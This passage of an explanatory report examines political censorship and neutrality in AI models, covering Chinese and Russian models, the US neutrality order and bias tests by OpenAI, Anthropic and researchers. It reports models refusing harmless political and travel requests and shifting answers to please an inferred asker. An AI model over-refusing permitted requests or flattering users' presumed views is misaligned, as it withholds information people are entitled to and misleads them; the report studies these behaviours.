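The only before-and-after comparison here includes just one Chinese model released before the 2023 Measures took effect, a version of ChatGLM. It refused far less than the three later Chinese models, while American models barely changed over the same period. Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, so they couldn't have chosen them to suit the later models. But they warn that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Even before August 2023, the deep synthesis rules already applied and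 companies had seen the draft Measures.

Official reports provide more direct evidence of pressure on companies. In a 2025 account quoted by Pan and Xu, Beijing's regulators said that, during a campaign against the misuse of AI, BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Officials have an incentive to exaggerate their success, and they didn't publish the models' answers from before and after the changes. Still, the account shows regulation affecting both training data and filters. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also says it filtered its WanJuan dataset to fit "mainstream Chinese values". This phrase closely resembles the values clauses, but the laboratory doesn't say that a rule required the filtering. Ryan and colleagues traced Chinese text used to train DeepSeek's image model to that dataset.

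Caution is the hardest cause to separate from the law. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government but didn't involve mobilising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked three of these models only to classify requests, the models correctly labelled criticism as involving no mobilisation 95 percent of the time, so they could tell the two kinds of request apart. The companies may have blocked too much because a vague rule makes mistakes risky, or training against other harmful requests may have made the models more likely to refuse political ones too.

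American models were also more cautious about China, although China's rules don't bind them when they serve users elsewhere. They refused 23 percent of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy. If whatever caused this difference affected the Chinese models equally, it would account for more than a third of the 62-point gap in those models' refusals. Chinese law is probably responsible for a good part of the remaining 39 points, either directly or through companies' fear of breaking it. The case that the law also caused the favourable tone is much weaker, because state media can produce that tone without any AI rule.

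### Use abroad and adapted models

China's rules also affect users abroad. A student in Vancouver who uses Qwen through an American host will get far more answers than she would through Alibaba's service. But she will get fewer answers in Chinese than in English, and the results for Kimi suggest that the Chinese answers will also contain more official talking points. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of such bias in every model it tested, and warns that people in the diaspora may therefore receive information the state manipulated mainly for readers in China.

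A company that builds on a Chinese model can inherit its refusals without noticing. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. A foreign travel agency that built a chatbot on DeepSeek and tested it only on hotels and train times might never discover this refusal.

Censorship may also carry over when a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek made six such models by training versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers from R1. *R1dacted* tested all six with 10,030 sensitive prompts. One model avoided a sensitive question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and recommending the official documentation. The Qwen versions may have avoided such questions before distillation, so refusals by the Llama versions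 would be better evidence that distillation transfers censorship.

Developers can undo much of this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* reports that because DeepSeek published R1's weights, independent groups have been able to edit them to produce versions that answer sensitive political questions and perform almost as well on standard tests. Most businesses that download a model won't edit it, especially if they don't know there is a problem.

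Foreign speech laws may also influence models that no foreign government regulates. The Oversight Board's test of ten mostly American models compared requests for political criticism in five countries with restrictive speech laws and five freer ones. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the freer ones (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. The researchers worked from Australia, where both flyers would be legal.

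Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused one request on the grounds that criticising government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Google's Gemini 3 Pro usually cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests about any country. American developers can evidently build models that don't apply foreign speech laws to users elsewhere, though models from the same company can differ in this.

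State media from other countries may influence models as China's do. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers about 37 countries in the local language and in English. Where the press was less free, the answer in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. This is only a correlation, but each country chosen is home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers, so local media probably supplied much of the training text in that language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) has since identified state media from all those countries in text used to train models. A government can therefore influence foreign chatbots by publishing a lot of free text.

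### Russian models

The evidence on Russian models mostly concerns refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compares how often models refused to answer questions about political figures. Sber's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and no other developer's models were so clearly more restrictive in their home language. Some refusals only meant that a model didn't recognise the person, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, because a Russian company's model should have more information in Russian than in other languages.

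The 2026 AI law can't be the cause, since the study appeared more than a year before Putin signed it. The companies may have been responding to Russia's many other speech laws, or may have wanted to keep their chatbots out of politics. The filter that T-invariant noticed in Yandex's assistant fits either explanation.

Buyl and colleagues included three Russian models, which were relatively favourable both to figures the researchers had tagged as supportive of the United States and to figures tagged as critical of it. That doesn't fit a simple official line. The language of the question had a clearer effect. Across all developers' models, answers in Russian were more critical of the West, which could come from the Russian text they were all trained on.

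None of these studies tests Russian models against the seventeen traditional values or compares a model's answers before and after the 2022 decree that lists them. They also don't show whether YandexGPT 5 Pro inherited Chinese answers from Qwen. A comparison before and after the AI law is still possible, because the duties for developers of sovereign and national models don't begin until March 2027. Researchers would need to record GigaChat's and YandexGPT's answers before then, using their own questions rather than the official test tasks.

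### American models and the 2025 order

None of the studies here compares American models before and after President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological neutrality. The Oversight Board tested whether some models released after the order, such as Gemini 3 Pro, would criticise political leaders, but we can learn little from that about the order's effect.

Comparing old and new models wouldn't settle whether the order changed what they say, because developers replace their models every few months for reasons unrelated to federal contracts. Developers were also making different political choices before the order. In 2024, Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini more favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok more favourable to figures who stressed national sovereignty. If the two became more alike after July 2025, the cause might be the order, criticism from customers or a change in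 training data.

Since vendors can sell agencies a separate version, researchers who test only the public chatbot could miss an effect of value requirements. A better test would compare an agency's version with the public version of the same model, using the same questions on the same day. That would require the agency's cooperation. Agencies could also publish the system prompts and bias test results they get from vendors.

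## Can a neutrality requirement avoid choosing values?

Supporters of the US approach can argue that it differs fundamentally from China's and Russia's because a neutral model sets out the arguments and leaves the choice to the user, while a model required to be patriotic must take its country's side. Critics reply that someone still has to decide which questions are open, which facts are settled and what a balanced answer contains, and that those decisions require value judgments.

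Some of the critics also make a good case for neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neutral model respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and that reasonable people disagree about questions where nobody can be sure who is right. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason from conflict mediation, which is that two sides have a better chance of settling their other disputes if they trust the same source of information.

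These reasons for neutrality rest on values such as tolerance and personal autonomy. An official who thinks chatbots should teach citizens to love their country may not accept them. But people can value tolerance and still hold almost any opinion on taxes or abortion, so a neutrality requirement commits them to much less than a list of twelve or seventeen national values does.

### Three neutral answers about the death penalty

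The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked AI models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that one of Alibaba's models favoured abolition, arguing that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and Americans who read it thought it leaned left. A developer could make the answer neutral in at least three ways.

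The model could refuse to take sides by declining to answer or by describing only the current law. But even a bare fact can favour one side. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about how much to spend on schools by stating the current share of the budget, which some users will take as approval of that amount. Describing only the states' current laws on execution could have the same effect.

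The model could instead describe each side's arguments fairly, explaining that courts sometimes convict innocent people and can't undo an execution, and that some people think certain murderers deserve to die or that executions deter others. The user learns more this way. But someone has to decide how to present the evidence on deterrence, and whether people who would execute only terrorists count as a third side.

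A model could instead match public opinion. If 55 percent of Americans supported the death penalty, the model could endorse it, or give supporters' views 55 percent of its answer. Next year's poll might reverse the result. The developer would also have to choose whose opinion to match, since people in Texas, Vermont and France may disagree.

A developer can't fully satisfy all three meanings of neutrality at once. Refusing to answer withholds the arguments that a fair hearing requires, and a fair hearing may give a small minority's view as much space as the majority's.

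### Who decides what is contested

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, partly because the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are also a position. Staying silent also tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They recommend approximating neutrality instead, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that because neutrality isn't well defined, political bias can't be either.

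Fisher and colleagues' own experiment shows how hard it is to avoid choosing values. They turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions and decided that a good model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 65 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69 percent of the time and avoided the question another 17 percent. The researchers call their preferred answers subjective. Most people would probably share their preference, but a government that rejects some of those rights would call Claude the more neutral model. The declaration also includes a right to life, so an opponent of the death penalty could argue that the death penalty is a settled question too.

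Treating a settled question as open can be just as bad. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left the answer up to the individual. Hall recounts this in *AI's Political Architecture* as a warning against insisting on neutrality in every case. Google quickly fixed that answer, but developers still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough for a model to take a position.

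The US government has required balance before, under the Fairness Doctrine. From 1949, radio and television stations had to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said that many stations avoided such issues so that they wouldn't have to give airtime to every view. The doctrine may therefore have reduced coverage of controversial issues. The government dropped it in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many more sources of news.

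A fair hearing also requires a rule about who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest counting people instead of judging arguments. If an answer has room for *k* positions, one such method guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. That threshold is half the population with two positions, but only 20 percent with five. The designer doesn't have to judge whether an idea is plausible, but someone still has to choose *k* and the population.

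Another objection is that equal treatment favours the status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal treatment gives a small group more attention than its size alone would, that favouring the weaker side would drive the stronger side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. The second reply is persuasive if the aim is a source that everyone trusts, but it will not convince someone who puts justice for the weaker side ahead of trust.

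### Questionnaires and readers' ratings

Many researchers have given models the same political questionnaires that people take. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left on all three questionnaires it used, but their answers shifted a lot when the prompt indicated that a conservative Republican was asking. The scores may therefore partly reflect a tendency to agree with whoever seems to be asking.

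*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a model's position can change with a questionnaire's wording, language and answer format, so running the questionnaire only once is unreliable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) likewise concludes that measured bias depends on the test used. Even if a questionnaire were perfectly reliable, using it to measure neutrality would mean assuming that its midpoint is neutral, and Fisher and colleagues reject that assumption.

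Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics for partisan slant, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). This produced 180,126 evaluations. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's.

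Because readers from both parties agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. But the method measures perceived slant, and Hall acknowledges that readers may see a true answer as biased or a false one as fair. This matters less here because most of the questions were about conflicts between values. A test about vaccines or election results would be much harder to interpret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

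OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- repeating and amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
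- refusing political questions without a good reason.

GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. The worst of the older models, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any political bias, but most people ask about other things, so that figure is a poor guide to bias in political conversations. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so its staff couldn't produce a perfectly neutral answer by the company's own standard.

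Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another for an essay defending the Republicans'. A Claude model checks whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. The test also measures how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views. Both companies treat many refusals as failures, so a chatbot that stayed neutral by declining every political question would do badly on either test.

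A model can do well on Anthropic's main measure by arguing equally well for each side when asked, but it could still give a partisan opinion in response to an open question. Anthropic weights all the prompt pairs equally, so a topic that hardly anyone discusses counts as much as immigration.

### Approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They measure each side's average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, then discard any answer if another one scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. From the answers that remain, they choose the one with the smallest difference between the two averages. They discard answers first because an answer that both sides equally dislike would otherwise count as neutral.

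Researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts about 20 US issues and generated eight answers to each. Five were default answers from different companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and a "balanced" answer with a short paragraph for each side. 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them.

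The table shows the approval ratings for the default answers beside Anthropic's even-handedness scores. The two tests mostly used different versions of the models, and developers have since released newer ones.

| Developer | Even-handedness (2025) | Approval from the conservative side (2026) | Approval from the liberal side (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95% | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Google | 97% | 0.62 | 0.69 |
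| OpenAI | 89% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The balanced answer scored 0.68 with conservatives, higher than any of these defaults, and 0.69 with liberals. It beat Grok's average with both groups, even though Grok's two ratings are almost equal. Answers written for one side scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other, so approval was only about 0.06 points lower when people got balance instead of agreement. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent, mostly because they objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant gave "There is no place for school vouchers, period" as the reason for rejecting a balanced answer on another issue.

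xAI's Grok shows how much the choice of measure matters. It looks neutral in the table, but in a late-summer 2025 repeat of the Westwood study, Americans rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Part of the difference may come from changes between versions. The tests also ask for different things, since a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when answering a plain question. And Grok's near-equal average in 2026 hides large swings, because its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. A buyer who looked only at the average would miss this.

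### Who judges the answers

Hall objects to both companies' tests because they use the companies' own models as judges, which may not detect biases they share with the models being tested. Anthropic partly answers this by also using GPT-5 as a judge, which agreed with Claude on 92 percent of individual judgements of even-handedness. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85 percent of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

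The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differed most on Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit when one of the two answers merely called the issue complex, while Claude required comparable substance in both. Both standards of balance are defensible, and the choice between them changed Llama's score.

Comparisons with human raters also suggest caution about model judges. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average ratings of three model judges correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.626, which is enough to detect a general trend but leaves plenty of disagreement about individual answers. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave model judges an eight-part definition of neutrality, then repeated some of the assessments without it, and 86 percent of the ratings were identical.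 The ratings evidently reflected an idea of neutrality learned in training, so whoever trained the judges had already made some of the choices about what counts as neutral.

Another option is to rely on expert judgment. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts in fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and turned their reasoning into a flowchart. The flowchart sorts user requests by type and applies a different standard to each type. For example, a model should argue one side if the user asks it to, but should correct a false premise.

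Two experts who applied the flowchart separately reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement on which way the biased answers leaned was 0.65, slightly below the researchers' own minimum of 0.67. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim their definition is the only or best one, and say that a different panel might set different standards. They work with Forum AI, which develops evaluations like this one, so they have an interest in showing that outside experts are necessary.

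### Whether asking for neutrality works

A developer can make answers seem more neutral just by asking the model to be neutral. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this, readers saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and trusted the answers more. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance". A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty also included strong arguments for both sides and a note that the states disagree.

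Stray and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's balanced answers 0.08 points more than its default answers, while liberals approved of them 0.03 points less. But the instructions for the balanced answers set a format as well as an attitude, so the improvement may come from giving each side its own paragraph.

An instruction can also change the tone more than the content. A model could add "this is a complex issue" to a one-sided answer and seem fairer without telling the reader anything new. The flowchart used by Goldfarb and colleagues therefore fails answers that use nuance to disguise a one-sided case.

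### The concepts that the US order names

The US order doesn't choose among the three meanings of neutrality. Its ban on judgments that developers intentionally encode comes closest to what the philosopher John Rawls called neutrality of aim. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) explains that Rawls distinguished this from neutrality of effect, which he thought impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate. Developers can comply with this part of the order, since they can avoid trying to help a party even if their model ends up helping one. But officials can't observe a developer's intentions. If they infer them from the model's answers, they have to use one of the measures above and accept its assumptions.

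DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the concepts it lists, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, come mostly from the political left. Supporters can answer that naming DEI is not partisan because these concepts are examples of distorted fact. The order states that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes".

That defence works for the pictures of Vikings, but the truth-seeking principle already covers false history, whatever ideology produced it. If DEI were objectionable only because it distorts facts, the neutrality principle wouldn't need to mention it. The concepts also aren't simply false, since a claim of systemic racism usually combines evidence about how institutions treat people of different races with a judgement about what is fair. A model can distort the subject by exaggerating the evidence or by leaving it out.

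Suppose an official asks a model whether a company should keep its diversity programme. Supporters of such programmes often rely on concepts in the order's list, so a model that avoided those concepts would present only the opponents' case fairly. An even-handed rule would name dogmas from both sides or, like the budget office's memo, from neither.

The survey results give supporters a better argument. If most models lean left, a government that wants balance has reason to look for left-leaning bias first. But that justifies testing, and the tests should be able to find bias in either direction. In Stray and colleagues' study, most models' default answers on school vouchers pleased conservatives more than liberals, and a reviewer looking only for DEI would miss that.

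### What disclosure can achieve

The order directs the budget office to let vendors take different approaches, and the office's memo sets no test of neutrality. In practice, each vendor chooses its own definition of neutrality and often evaluates its own product against it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing this self-evaluation. Outside testers would have less reason to overrate a product, but they would still have to choose a definition.

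Disclosure is most useful if it reveals that choice. An agency that receives an even-handedness score of 95 percent should also ask for the test questions, the grader's instructions and some of the failed answers. It should also ask which languages were tested, because *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models and found that their political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. According to the memo from the Office of Management and Budget, agencies will sometimes need scores that compare languages. An office that serves many Spanish speakers could learn very little from an English score.

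Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's economic and social leanings separately, along with information about its training data and the people who rated its answers. Hall wants developers to disclose when a model stays neutral and when it asserts a conclusion. A buyer could then see that a model treats the death penalty as an open question and climate change as settled, and decide whether to accept that.

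Labelling a model as biased doesn't remove the bias. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A rule that required only disclosure would still come closest to avoiding a choice of political values, because the state would be requiring a procedure rather than a value. The US order also requires neutrality, so an agency that reads the documents still has to decide which kind of neutrality it wants. If it preferred a model that argues both sides of the death penalty to one that declines the question, it would have to defend that preference as a judgement about what its staff should hear.
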